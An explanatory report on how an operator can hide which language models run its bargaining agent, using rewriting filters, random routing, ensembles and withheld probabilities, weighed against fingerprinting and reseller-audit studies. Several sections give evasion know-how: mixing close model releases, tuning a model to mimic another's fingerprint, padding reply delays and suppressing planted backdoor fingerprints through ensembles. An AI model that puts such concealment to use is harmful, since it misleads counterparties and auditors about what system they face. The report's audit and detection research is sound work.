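Suppose each model takes half a second to begin and then writes 80 tokens per second, and the answer is 200 tokens long. Without a filter, the counterparty sees the first words after 0.5 seconds and the last after 3. With one, the filter model starts at 3 seconds, its first words appear at 3.5, and its last at 6. The complete answer takes twice as long, and the wait for the first word is seven times as long. A person chatting with a shopping assistant would notice the delay. It probably wouldn't matter to another company's agent, which usually needs the whole message before it can reply.

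The operator could restore some of the streaming by rewriting one sentence at a time. But this would preserve the order and number of sentences, and the filter model would have to reword each one without knowing what comes next.

The added cost depends mostly on how much text the filter model reads. Suppose both models have the same prices, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. If the first model reads a 3,000-token conversation and writes 200 tokens, this costs as much as reading 4,000 tokens. A filter model that reads only the instruction, the latest question and the answer, 450 tokens in total, and writes another 200 adds the cost of reading 1,450 tokens, or 36%. If it also reads the whole conversation, it adds 111%.

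A smaller filter model would reduce both the delay and the bill. Kurian and colleagues suggest using one because their filter only has to reword text. Yuan and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model and found that it added little to the cost of generating the summaries.

Checking the rewrites brings back some of the delay. Kurian and colleagues tried using a third model to judge whether each rewrite matched the original in meaning and style. Its grades were inconsistent, it made the process much slower, and it added little information beyond cosine similarity. They also suggest regenerating any rewrite whose similarity is too low, but each new attempt would add another three seconds in the example above. The software would also have to hold back the whole rewrite until it passed the check.

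### When a rewrite changes the deal

A similarity check can also miss the errors that matter most in a negotiation. Suppose the buyer's agent writes: "I can pay $62 for this bicycle if you include the lock, and my courier will collect both on Saturday morning at around ten thirty." The filter model rewords the message but changes $62 to $82. The seller sees only the reworded version and accepts, although the buyer's limit was $80.

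The simplest way to turn a message into a vector is to count its words. This message has 25 different words, each used once. If only the price changes, the two versions share 24 words and each vector has a length of 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. That is slightly higher than the average for the best Oak Ridge instruction. Modern embedding models do more than count words and would give a different figure, but they also compress the whole message into a single vector, in which the price is one detail among many. A threshold strict enough to catch the wrong price would probably reject many harmless rewrites, since they change far more words.

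Conditions are even easier to lose. A rewriter using a friendly tone might produce "I can pay $62 for this bicycle, and it would be great if you could include the lock." The price and items are still correct, but the lock is now a request instead of a condition, so the seller can accept the $62 and keep the lock.

Some instructions encourage such changes. The longest one in the Oak Ridge experiment told the filter model to remove identifying details and "introduce plausible, misleading alternatives". The instruction referred to details that identify the model, but a filter model that misjudges which details those are could invent a delivery date. This instruction tied for the highest average similarity of the seven, at 0.968. Yuan and colleagues observed that rewarding a rewriter only for disguise during training can also lead it to alter the content, so they ranked candidate rewrites by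 factual accuracy first and disguise second.

An operator can tell the second model what to preserve. Modarres and colleagues told their paraphrasing model to keep every number, name, qualification and expression of uncertainty, and to stay within about 15% of the original length. Ordinary software could then compare the numbers before and after rewriting, which would catch the $82 but not the lost condition.

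It would be safer to keep the terms away from the filter. The agent could put the price, items and conditions in a fixed form that the software copies unchanged, and the filter model would reword only the conversation around it. Both sides would have to agree that the form prevails if the two conflict. The software should also put the reworded messages, rather than the originals, into the first model's record of the conversation. Otherwise the agent may later insist on the lock, a condition the seller never saw.

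## Sending each request to a randomly chosen model

In mixed routing, the operator's software picks a model at random for each request and sends it the whole conversation. Different models can therefore decide the offers within one negotiation, whereas a rewriting filter leaves them all to one model. The bicycle seller might get the agent's first offer from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and its second from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, without being told that the model has changed.

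Random routing disrupts any classifier that assumes one model wrote all the answers. If the software chooses evenly between two models, the chance that all eight of LLMmap's probes reach the same one is 2 × (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or less than 1%. A classifier that judges each answer separately doesn't rely on that assumption. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which needs only one answer, would probably name each model about half the time. The seller would then know both models, but not which one will write the next message.

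The best evidence on mixed routing comes from audits of resellers. These firms sell access to many developers' models through a single account, and may secretly run a cheaper model than the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They used LLMmap to check eight models at each of three resellers. Of the 24 offerings, eleven matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

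Some resellers may swap the model for only a fraction of requests, and several research groups have built tests to catch this. Detecting these swaps is technically the same problem as detecting an operator that mixes models to hide them, but an auditor's job is easier than the bicycle seller's. The reseller names the model it claims to run, so the auditor only has to check whether the responses differ from that model's. The auditor can also send the same short question hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, and can usually set the temperature and instructions.

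The seller has no advertised model to check, doesn't know the buyer's instructions, and may see only a dozen messages, each dependent on the earlier ones. A firm that deals with the same operator's agents thousands of times can pool their answers, which puts it in a position much closer to the auditor's.

### Working out the shares

Suppose the software sends a request to model B with probability π and to model A otherwise. For any possible answer *x*, let *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) be the probabilities that the two models give it. The answer can arrive in two ways. The software can choose A, with probability 1 − π, and A can then answer *x*, or the software can choose B, with probability π, and B can then answer *x*. Adding the two gives the probability that the counterparty observes:

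*P*(*x*) = (1 − π) *A*(*x*) + π *B*(*x*)

Suppose the probe asks for a number from 1 to 10. Model A answers "7" 80% of the time, model B answers it 30% of the time, and the hidden agent answers it 55% of the time. Then 0.55 = 0.80 − 0.50π, where π is the share of requests sent to model B, so π is one half.

In practice, the counterparty has to estimate the 55% from a limited number of answers. With *n* independent answers, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*). Dividing this by 0.50, the gap between the two models, gives the standard error of the estimated share of requests sent to model B. That error is about 0.044 with 500 answers, 0.14 with 50 and 0.29 with 12. With 12 answers, an even mixture could easily look like a service that uses model B for a fifth of requests, or for four fifths.

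A single probe also can't show that there is a mixture, because some model C might answer "7" 55% of the time by itself. A second probe helps rule this out. If A picks "blue" from a list of colors 20% of the time and B picks it 60% of the time, an even mixture picks it 40% of the time. C would have to match that figure too, and each further probe makes such a coincidence less likely.

The counterparty may not know which two models to consider. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, and LLMmap's 42 form 861. If the operator uses three models, 16 candidates form 560 combinations, each with two unknown shares. With more combinations, a wrong one is more likely to fit the answers about as well as the true one, so the counterparty needs more data.

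### An audit with five short questions

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned this calculation into a practical test called distributional fingerprint auditing. It uses five questions, each asking for a choice from a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colors. The researchers asked each of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each question 1,000 times and recorded how often the model gave each answer. An auditor then asks the suspect service each question 50 times. For the four models with cost estimates, these 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

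To analyze a suspected mixture, the program tries each candidate for the second model with every possible share π and chooses the combination with the highest score. The score measures how probable the combination makes the service's answers. It is the sum of *n*(*x*) log[(1 − π) *A*(*x*) + π *B*(*x*)] over all the answers to all five questions, where *n*(*x*) is the number of times the service gave answer *x*.

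When a single hidden model answered every request, one answer to each question was enough to identify it 63% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 candidates. Accuracy rose to 98% with five answers to each question and 99.9% with ten. Estimating each model's share of requests took far more data. For an even mixture, the typical error in the estimated share was 0.061 with 50 answers to each question and 0.030 with 200. Four times as many answers halved the error, as the standard-error formula predicts.

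These results come from simulations. Miao and colleagues drew artificial answers from the frequencies they had recorded for each model, and their program used nearly the same frequencies as its reference. A real counterparty's reference would be less exact, because it would come from a separate sample and the developer might update the model in the meantime. The researchers also gave the program the identity of the advertised model, so it only had to find the second one. They leave tests on live services with mixed routing to future work.

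The operator's instructions cause more trouble. The researchers kept the model the same but changed the system prompt or other settings, then checked whether the service still matched its own reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol never passed after any of the larger changes, which included adding a persona or a long, irrelevant text. A shopping agent's instructions are at least as intrusive as those larger changes. The altered answers may still resemble the right model's answers more than any other model's, but a counterparty that wants to estimate each model's share of requests would probably have to collect its reference answers under instructions similar to the operator's.

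### How small a share escapes notice

Tests are less likely to detect a second model when it answers a smaller share of requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied a test that compares a service's answers with the genuine model's, without trying to identify a substitute. They mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from compressed copies of the same models, which store their numbers less precisely and are cheaper to run. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service only about 5% of the time. It was set to flag an honest service just as often, so it had in effect stopped working.

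Small shares are much harder to detect, as the number example shows. The frequency of "7" falls from 80% to 55% if model B handles half the requests, but only to 75% if it handles a tenth. With *n* answers, the standard error of a frequency near 80% is about 0.4/√*n*. For the drop to be twice the standard error, the counterparty needs about 10 answers when B handles half the requests and 256 when it handles a tenth. Dividing B's share by 5 therefore multiplies the number of answers needed by 25.

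The number of answers needed rises more slowly as model B's share falls if B sometimes gives an answer that A almost never gives, because a single such answer is strong evidence. Suppose half of B's answers are of this kind. If B handles a tenth of requests, each answer has a 5% chance of being one of them, and 59 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If B handles half, 11 are enough. Cutting B's share to a fifth of its previous size therefore requires only about five times as many answers.

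Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that real models often behave this way. Their audit, IRIS, prompts models for short random strings, such as eight digits or a series of coin flips, which language models produce with characteristic biases. The researchers simulated mixed services by combining real answers from 17 models. For typical pairs, a second model that answered 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of requests became detectable after roughly 64, 32, 16 or 8 requests, respectively. Requesting longer strings didn't reliably help. Even a long answer comes from one model, so evidence of mixing builds up only over separate requests.

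Those figures describe how well the audit's scores separated honest services from mixed ones. A stricter version used 80 requests and an alarm threshold fixed in advance. When the second model handled 30% of requests, it detected the mixing 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. It still detected the mixing 78% of the time when the second model was missing from the audit's library, as an operator's privately tuned model would probably be.

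If the second model is unknown, the audit can still calculate the minimum share of requests that go to it. In the number example, model A gives an answer other than "7" 20% of the time, and the hidden agent does so 45% of the time. The unknown model can do so at most 100% of the time, so it must receive at least (0.45 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 31%, of the requests.

The 85% figure covers 218 of the 272 ordered pairs that the 17 models can form. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the two models' answers were too similar. This was often because the models were closely related, such as different sizes of Qwen3.

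### Audits that look like ordinary use

An operator might notice 80 requests for random digits. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary prompts, including real users' messages, programming tasks and mathematics questions. The auditor runs the advertised model on their own computer and measures how unlikely it would be to produce each answer from the service. An honest reseller's choice of temperature or similar settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the program first corrects for this overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still far less likely than expected, since these probably came from another model.

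With 200 requests, this method detected a substitute that handled 10% of them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. The method detected it 33% of the time in one setting with short answers and 0% of the time in one with long answers.

The bicycle seller could not easily use this method. It requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. It also requires the text the model was answering, and the seller can't see the buyer's private instructions. When Mei and colleagues audited a service that openly adds its own system prompt, the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though it was selling the advertised model. Almost every shopping agent has hidden instructions,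 so the method would probably flag most of them whether or not the operator mixes models.

Factual questions are less sensitive to instructions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the length of a minor river, to which a model reliably gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. If a question is too easy, every model gives the same answer, and if it is too obscure, even the same model keeps changing its guess. Each model tends to repeat its own answer on questions between these extremes.

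The researchers tested this method under six combinations of temperature, role instructions and, in some cases, added documents. It detected all 60 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 30 honest services. Under the same conditions, their adaptation of LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of the 30, and IRIS wrongly flagged 6. The comparison comes from the method's own developers, but it suggests that a counterparty who doesn't know a service's instructions should ask about facts rather than request random choices.

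Fang and colleagues also simulated mixed routing by replaying stored answers. Each request contained up to ten questions, all answered by the same model, and the audit went through its full set of questions twice. It detected mixing 95% of the time once the second model's share reached 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes, or 22% to 55% for substitutes of the same class as the advertised model. If the auditor doesn't know which model is the second one, the method estimates the share separately for each candidate and reports the full range of estimates.

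All these tests are designed to detect small shares of replaced requests, because a reseller that wants to avoid detection would replace as few as it can. An operator that wants to keep the seller unsure which model it runs would instead split requests fairly evenly between models, which is the easiest mix to detect. Anyone who can send the operator a few hundred suitable questions will probably discover that it mixes models.

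The operator could make detection harder by mixing close relatives, such as two successive releases of the same model. It could also tune one model to resemble another, since Zhang, Li and Wang showed that a model can learn to imitate another's fingerprint. But close relatives may well bargain in similar ways. If they do, the seller loses little by rehearsing against the wrong one, so the mixture gives the operator little protection.

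### Per request, per conversation or by topic

The software described so far makes a new random choice for every request. It could instead choose once at the start of each conversation, or assign each topic to a particular model. Routing by topic isn't random, but many services already do it to save money or improve their answers.

| | Per request | Per conversation | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|
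| What it hides | Which model will write the next message | Which model will handle the next conversation | Which model handles topics the counterparty hasn't tried |
| Consistency | Tone and strategy can change between messages | Steady within a conversation | Steady within a topic |
| Cached context | Each model must read the conversation separately | Kept | Lost when the topic moves to a new model |
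| Delay | Varies between messages | Varies between conversations | Varies between topics |
| Average quality | Average of the models, weighted by share | The same average | Above that average if each model gets its best topics |

Choosing a model at random for each request hides the most during a negotiation. Even a seller who knows both models and how often each is used can't tell which will answer next. But the seller can rent both models and choose between them with the same probabilities, so its rehearsals match the real agent on average.

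The disadvantage is that the agent may contradict itself. In Liang and Xu's experiments, buyers using Qwen won far more of the gains than buyers using OpenAI's models. An agent that switches between such models could be firm in one message and generous in the next. If one model called $65 its final offer and the other then offered $70, the seller would learn not to believe the agent's final offers.

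The operator can reduce this problem by giving both models the same private notes, with the buyer's limit, the last offer and a plan for the next one. But the more the notes specify, the less it matters which model reads them, and a detailed plan written by one model would bring back that model's bargaining habits. The second model also reads the first one's earlier messages and may copy their style, which the mixture formula doesn't account for. This could make the agent sound more consistent and its wording harder to attribute to either model.

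Routing each conversation to a single model avoids contradictions but lets the seller combine clues from several messages to identify that model. Suppose the seller has narrowed the choice to two models, and each message contains a clue as strong as the answer "7" in the earlier example. Three such clues, if independent, raise the odds in favor of model A to (0.80/0.30)<sup>3</sup>, or about 19 to 1. The seller can then use what it learned in rehearsals with that model for the rest of the conversation.

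A seller that recognizes the tougher of the two models could also break off and start again, hoping for the softer one. If each model gets half the requests, reaching the softer one would take two attempts on average. The operator could prevent this by always assigning a returning seller the same model, but the seller could then use what it learned last time.

Routing by topic hides nothing from a seller who only talks about bicycles, because the same model handles every message, but it can mislead a seller who relies on separate probes. If one model handles haggling and another handles everything else, a seller who asks about random numbers or minor rivers will identify a model that never bargains. Cai and colleagues warn that dishonest resellers can exploit this. Fang and colleagues warn that the share they estimate may not represent a service's ordinary traffic if routing depends on the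 question. The seller's best response is to study the haggling itself or to put probes into messages about the sale.

The operator also has to run the switching itself. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5, so some requests to the same product went to different underlying models. If a shopping agent uses a product like this, the seller can pay for access to the same product, including its router, and practise on it beforehand.

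### Quality and price

If one model handles 90% of tasks well and another handles 80%, choosing between them at random with equal probability handles 85% well on average. Random routing gains nothing from the models' different strengths, because it ignores what each request is about. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it as the lower bound in a comparison of routing methods covering 33 models and 21 sets of tasks.

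An operator can't count on a router that considers each request to make up for the performance lost by choosing models at random. The comparison confirmed that different models lead in different fields, such as mathematics and programming, so such a router should do better than random choice. But several recent routers, including a commercial one from OpenRouter, failed to beat the single model with the best average score, and they didn't reliably save money without losing accuracy. The leading routers performed about as well as a simple rule that assigns each set of tasks to the model that does best on it. A router that does help will therefore tend to follow the topic, which makes its choices easier to predict.

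*LLMRouter* (2026) is more favorable to routing. In its tests, always using the largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the requests that the largest one failed. The two findings are compatible, since the largest model isn't necessarily the best on average. *LLMRouter* also found that no router was best at every balance between quality and cost. One router ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost mattered most.

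Savings vary just as much between tasks. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews an earlier router that chose between GPT-4 and a weaker model. The router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. It cut them by a factor of 1.49 on school mathematics, where it kept 87% of the score, and by 1.41 on general knowledge. None of these comparisons involved haggling, where one bad message can cost more than many good ones save.

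An operator can hide its model most cheaply by mixing models of similar quality and price from different developers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to the price list in Miao and colleagues. Mixing them would leave the price per token unchanged, although one may write longer answers than the other. Replacing Claude with GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 and $0.50, would cut the average price by almost half, but the weaker model would then handle half of the buyer's messages.

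A larger pool is harder to identify but is likely to include weaker models. *LLMRouterBench* reports that each model added to a router's pool brought less benefit than the one before, and that a small, carefully chosen pool could do substantially better. The operator must also write and test its instructions for every model in the pool, since two models may interpret the same sentence about the buyer's limit differently.

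### Cached context and delay

Language models don't retain a conversation between requests, so the software sends the full text each time. Many services cache the part they have already processed and charge less for reading it again. A model switched in partway through a conversation has no cached copy to reuse.

Suppose a conversation is 3,000 tokens long, 2,900 of which were already there at the previous request, and the reply is 100 tokens. Suppose reading a cached token costs a tenth as much as reading a new one, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading a new one. If the same model continues, the message costs as much as reading 890 new tokens (290 + 100 + 500). If a different model takes over for the first time, it has to read all 3,000 tokens as new, so the message costs as much as reading 3,500 (3,000 + 500), which is almost four times as expensive.

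The extra cost arises mainly the first time the software uses each model, provided the model's service still has the earlier text in its cache when the software returns to it. Caches expire, so if the seller takes a day to answer, an agent with only one model will probably pay full price too.

Measurements of commercial resellers are consistent with such losses but don't prove their cause. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kind of 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service and through ten resellers. OpenAI's service read 48.7% of the input from its cache, while the resellers read between 0% and 34.7%. A reseller's low figure could result from switching models or from not supporting caching.

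The researchers also told the model a personal preference, changed it midway, and asked for it near the end. Through OpenAI's service, GPT-4o passed this test at the 24th turn in all five trials. Through one reseller, it passed only once. That reseller may have switched to a weaker model or secretly cut the earlier part of the conversation to save money. An operator that mixes models can avoid losing earlier turns by always sending the full conversation, but it still depends on the weakest model in the pool to use them correctly.

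Mixed routing adds less delay than a rewriting filter. Picking a model at random takes almost no time, only one model writes each answer, and the counterparty can see the words as the model writes them. But a model without a cached copy of the conversation takes longer to begin, because it has to process the whole conversation first.

The more serious problem is that response times can reveal which replies came from the same model. Lin and colleagues point out that models often differ in speed, so switching between them can produce two or more clusters of response times. If one model usually replies in two seconds and the other in five, the seller can sort the messages by delay and then identify the model behind each group as if the operator had never mixed them. The operator can prevent this by delaying the faster model's replies, but the agent is then always as slow as its slower model.

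## Combining several models in one answer

An ensemble runs several models on the same request and produces a single answer from their work, whereas mixed routing uses one model per request. The operator's software can average the models' probabilities for each next token, have every model write a complete answer and send the best one, or have one model merge the others' drafts. The method determines which model's traits the counterparty can still see.

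### Averaging token probabilities

To average, the software shows the text so far to every model, averages their probabilities for the next token, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If model *i* has weight λ<sub>*i*</sub> and gives token *y* the probability *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*), the ensemble writes *y* with this probability:

*P*(*y*) = λ<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) + λ<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) + … + λ<sub>*n*</sub>*M*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y*)

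Averaging applies the mixed-routing formula to each token instead of each request. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that picking one model at random for each token, using the weights as probabilities, and letting that model write the token alone produces the same distribution of text. Each model's habits therefore show in proportion to its weight. For a one-token answer, averaging gives exactly the same frequencies as mixed routing, so an audit like the one by Miao and colleagues, which uses five short questions, should estimate the weights just as well.

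Longer answers differ because each model has to continue text that another model may have started. Suppose one model always signs off "Best wishes" and the other "Kind regards", and each keeps its usual second word regardless of the first. Averaging the two models equally produces all four combinations equally often, including "Best regards" and "Kind wishes", which neither model writes alone. These hybrids could confuse a classifier trained on single models, but would help one trained on the ensemble.

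The equivalence holds only if the software draws tokens at random. If it always takes the token with the highest average probability, less likely tokens never appear. In the earlier example, model A answers "7" 80% of the time and model B 30% of the time. The average is 55%, so the ensemble would always answer "7", and the counterparty could no longer work out the weights from that question.

Blending at this level can also make the text worse. In *ToBlend* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2024), text blended from several older models misled some AI-writing detectors but not others, and human raters found it less coherent than ChatGPT's.

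### Choosing or merging complete answers

The software can instead collect a complete answer from each model and have another model choose one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) includes a prompt for this, in which the choosing model receives six answers in no particular order and must return only the identifier of the best one.

The chosen answer reaches the counterparty unchanged, with all the habits of the model that wrote it. A classifier that needs only one answer, like Sun and colleagues', should identify that model about as easily as if it were used alone. If one model's answer is chosen nine times in ten, the ensemble's output will look much like that model's.

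The rule for choosing between drafts adds its own pattern to the offers. Suppose two models draft offers for the folding bicycle, one at $60 and the other at $66, and the software always sends the lower offer. The agent will then bargain harder than either model would alone, and a seller who rehearses against just one of them will expect higher offers than the agent makes. But a seller who knows both models and guesses the rule can reproduce the pattern.

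Merging hides the individual drafts better. *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025), a survey, describes the basic version, in which a model receives several outputs and a prompt to combine them. In Mixture-of-Agents, models can read one another's drafts and write new ones over several rounds before a final model writes the answer.

The final model chooses every word, so its style should be the most visible, though it may be faint. When the models tested by Modarres and colleagues combined material from supplied sources, the classifier identified the right model only 39.4% of the time, slightly more often than when the models reworded passages. The classifier had not been trained on tasks of this kind, so a counterparty who trained one on them might do better. The test is also indirect, because the sources weren't drafts by other models.

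The drafts contribute content, such as which points to raise and how much to offer. As with a single rewriting filter, these choices can survive a complete change of wording. But the final model now has several sets of choices to select from or combine. If one draft offers $60 and another offers $70, the final model might use either figure or settle on $65, so the seller would have to copy the whole setup to predict the next offer.

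### Recognizing an agent without naming its models

A fixed ensemble matches no single entry in the counterparty's candidate set, so a closed-set classifier will label it as one of the ensemble's components or as some unrelated model. But while its models, weights and instructions stay the same, the ensemble behaves much the same from week to week, so a counterparty can record its behavior and recognize it later.

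*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes between picking a model from a known list and checking whether a service still matches an earlier reference. An operator may likewise want to hide which models it uses, or to stop a counterparty from recognizing the same agent when they meet again. A fixed ensemble may help hide the models but does little to prevent recognition.

Counterparties can already detect unfamiliar models fairly well. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) disguised multiple-choice questions as the tests websites use to keep out bots. With ten questions, they identified the right model among 25 in 99% of cases. They then removed five models from the candidate set, used 30 questions, and set the program to wrongly reject known models about 5% of the time. It flagged the five removed models as unknown 89.9% of the time and correctly identified the other 20 models 94.7%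 of the time.

Some ensembles may be even easier to flag than these single models. Asked to choose a color of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked red in all 20 trials and GPT-5.6 Luna picked blue in all 20. An even average of the two would pick red about half the time and blue about half the time, which neither model does.

To record a new single model, Yan and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 30 questions, at an estimated cost of $4.50 to $17. A counterparty can't rent a private ensemble, so it would have to get those 1,500 answers from the operator's agent, which would take 150 visits at ten questions per visit. A large marketplace could get that many visits, but a person selling one bicycle could not. But if the operator sells its shopping agent to the public, the seller can collect the answers as a customer.

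*Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that browse websites, recommends collecting data on unfamiliar agents and adding them to the database later. In that study, however, detecting unfamiliar agents was less reliable than identifying known ones. Seed-2-lite was the easiest agent to identify when it was in the database, but when it wasn't, detecting it as unknown was worse than chance on three of four datasets.

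Another method needs no list. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a program to judge whether two conversations, on topics such as customer support and negotiation, involved the same agent. In the main test, the different agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, none of which had appeared in training. Given one pair of conversations with the same agent and one pair with different agents, the program scored the same-agent pair higher 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94%.

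The program remained useful when another model paraphrased every reply. It also scored 93% on the public chat assistants of five airlines after the researchers removed the airlines' names. None of the agents they built was an ensemble, but the method doesn't require knowing what is inside an agent, only that the agent behaves consistently.

Recognizing a buyer's agent helps a seller less than knowing which model it runs. A seller who recognizes the agent can look up how it bargained last time, but can't practice against it hundreds of times without building or renting a copy.

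### Moving targets

To prevent recognition, the operator has to keep changing the ensemble. Security researchers tried something similar in "moving target" defenses, which switch among a pool of models. This older work concerns image and malware classifiers, not language models, and was meant to stop attackers from finding inputs that fool the classifier, not to hide which model was running. Still, it shows how outsiders can study a system that changes.

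Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) built such a defense, *Morphence-2.0*, for image classifiers. They made each pool of ten models by copying a single base model and adding random noise to each copy's internal numbers. They retrained each copy on differently altered images, such as rotated or shifted ones, and trained some copies to resist doctored images. A detector sends each new image to these hardened copies if it looks doctored and to the ordinary copies otherwise. The most confident model in that group gives the answer.

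Amich and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough time could work out which model answers which query. Their software therefore replaces the whole pool of models after a set number of queries (1,000 in their tests), so it must always have another pool ready. At one query per second, five reserve pools last 5,000 seconds, which gives the software about 83 minutes to make a new pool.

In the main independent evaluation, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested several of these defenses, including the original Morphence, on malware detectors, with discouraging results. They submitted the same files repeatedly and checked whether the verdicts changed. Two of the defenses, DeepMTD and MTDeep, hardly ever changed their verdicts over 100 repetitions, and MTDeep was in practice using only one of its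 models.

Morphence also gave the same answer for a repeated file until it renewed its pool. Rashid and Such submitted one file up to 10,000 times and inferred from when the verdict changed that Morphence renewed its pool after about 1,000 queries or fewer. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next renewal.

They recommend assuming outsiders will learn the settings, using more varied models, and not letting users' activity alone determine when the system changes. An operator that replaced its ensemble after every 50 conversations would break the last rule, since a counterparty could trigger the change by starting conversations. Changing at random times would be better. A counterparty could still compare the agent's answers from different weeks, but it would need many of them, because a language model's answers vary anyway.

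Rotating through a fixed set of ensembles only delays recognition. With ten ensembles, the counterparty has to record ten patterns instead of one. Morphence could keep producing new copies because its developers controlled the base model, whereas an operator that rents models can change only which models it combines, how it weights them and what instructions it gives them. Changing the instructions may help, since White and colleagues could distinguish agents that differed only in their instructions. But new instructions can also change how the agent bargains, so the operator would have to test the agent again.

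### Planted and natural fingerprints

The fingerprints described so far arise from ordinary training. Some owners also plant a fingerprint by training their model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase, so they can later show that somebody is using the model without permission. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, found that ensembles can suppress these planted replies.

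This doesn't show that natural style disappears. Only one model in the ensemble has learned the secret reply, so the others can outweigh it and remove the owner's evidence. A natural fingerprint is spread over all of a model's choices of words, layout and content. When the other models outweigh one of these habits, they replace it with their own, so the ensemble still has a fingerprint, though a different one.

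*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem for planted fingerprints when several agents work in sequence. An agent that prepares the user's message may alter the secret phrase, and one that writes the final response may drop the secret reply. This is also weak evidence about whether the final response has a recognizable style.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a counterparty can identify a language-model ensemble, or its components, from natural style. A good test would train one classifier on single models and another on ensembles, then check whether either could identify the components of a new combination. It would also check whether the counterparty could recognize the same ensemble weeks later.

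### What ensembles cost

Averaging requires every model to process every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues measured the speed of three small open models (OpenChat, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B) on Nvidia H100 processors. The last column shows the time needed to write a 200-token answer at those speeds.

| Method | Tokens per second | Time for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 54.4 | 3.7 seconds |
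| Averaging, models run in turn | 17.2 | 11.6 seconds |
| Averaging, models run at the same time | 31.6 | 6.3 seconds |
| One randomly chosen model per token | 46.2 | 4.3 seconds |

Running the models in parallel on separate processors doesn't restore the full speed, because the processors must exchange results after every token. Choosing one model to generate each token avoids most of the delay. A model chosen again after a gap has to process the tokens the others generated, but it can do so in a single step that takes about as long as generating one token.

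The models may also divide text into different tokens. If one treats "bicycle" as a single token and another splits it into "bi" and "cycle", the software has to translate their probabilities into a shared vocabulary before averaging them. The operator also needs access to those probabilities, which many rented models don't provide.

Choosing and merging avoid both problems because the models exchange ordinary text, but the extra answers cost money. In the earlier example, a model reads a 3,000-token conversation and writes 200 tokens, which costs 0.8 cents without caching at the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Generating three such answers and having a fourth model choose one costs about 2.6 cents if the fourth model reads only the latest question and the drafts. If it also reads the whole conversation and writes a merged answer, the total is about 3.4 cents, or 4.2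 times the original. Over a dozen messages of that size, merging adds about 31 cents, which is little compared with the price of an $80 bicycle but a lot for a service with millions of conversations.

The software also has to wait for the slowest draft. If each of three models independently takes more than five seconds on 10% of requests, at least one will do so on 27% of requests. The software could set a deadline and continue with the drafts that have arrived by then, but the quality of the answer would then depend on how busy each service was.

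Better answers may offset some of these costs. In the earlier example of two models that handle 90% and 80% of tasks well, at least one succeeds 98% of the time if their failures are independent. A perfect chooser would reach that figure, well above the average that random routing gives. The gain is smaller in practice because models often fail on the same tasks and choosers make mistakes.

The measured gains from averaging are smaller. Fu, Jiang and colleagues tested several combinations of small models on four benchmarks, and the ensembles scored between 1.1 points below and 6.7 points above their best single member. These results use the best weights found for each combination, so an operator that has to set weights in advance should expect smaller gains. Adding a third model to one of the pairs brought little further improvement.

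None of the benchmarks involved haggling, where averaging is particularly risky because it can produce a price that neither model would offer. If one model would offer $62 and the other $75, and both write numbers one digit at a time, the software may take the "7" from the second model and the "2" from the first, so the agent offers $72.

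## Withholding token probabilities

Software that averages several models' token probabilities has to get them from each model's service. A counterparty can also use these probabilities to identify a model, so an operator whose own service returns them can make identification harder by withholding them. Withholding them doesn't change the model's answers or how long it takes to write them.

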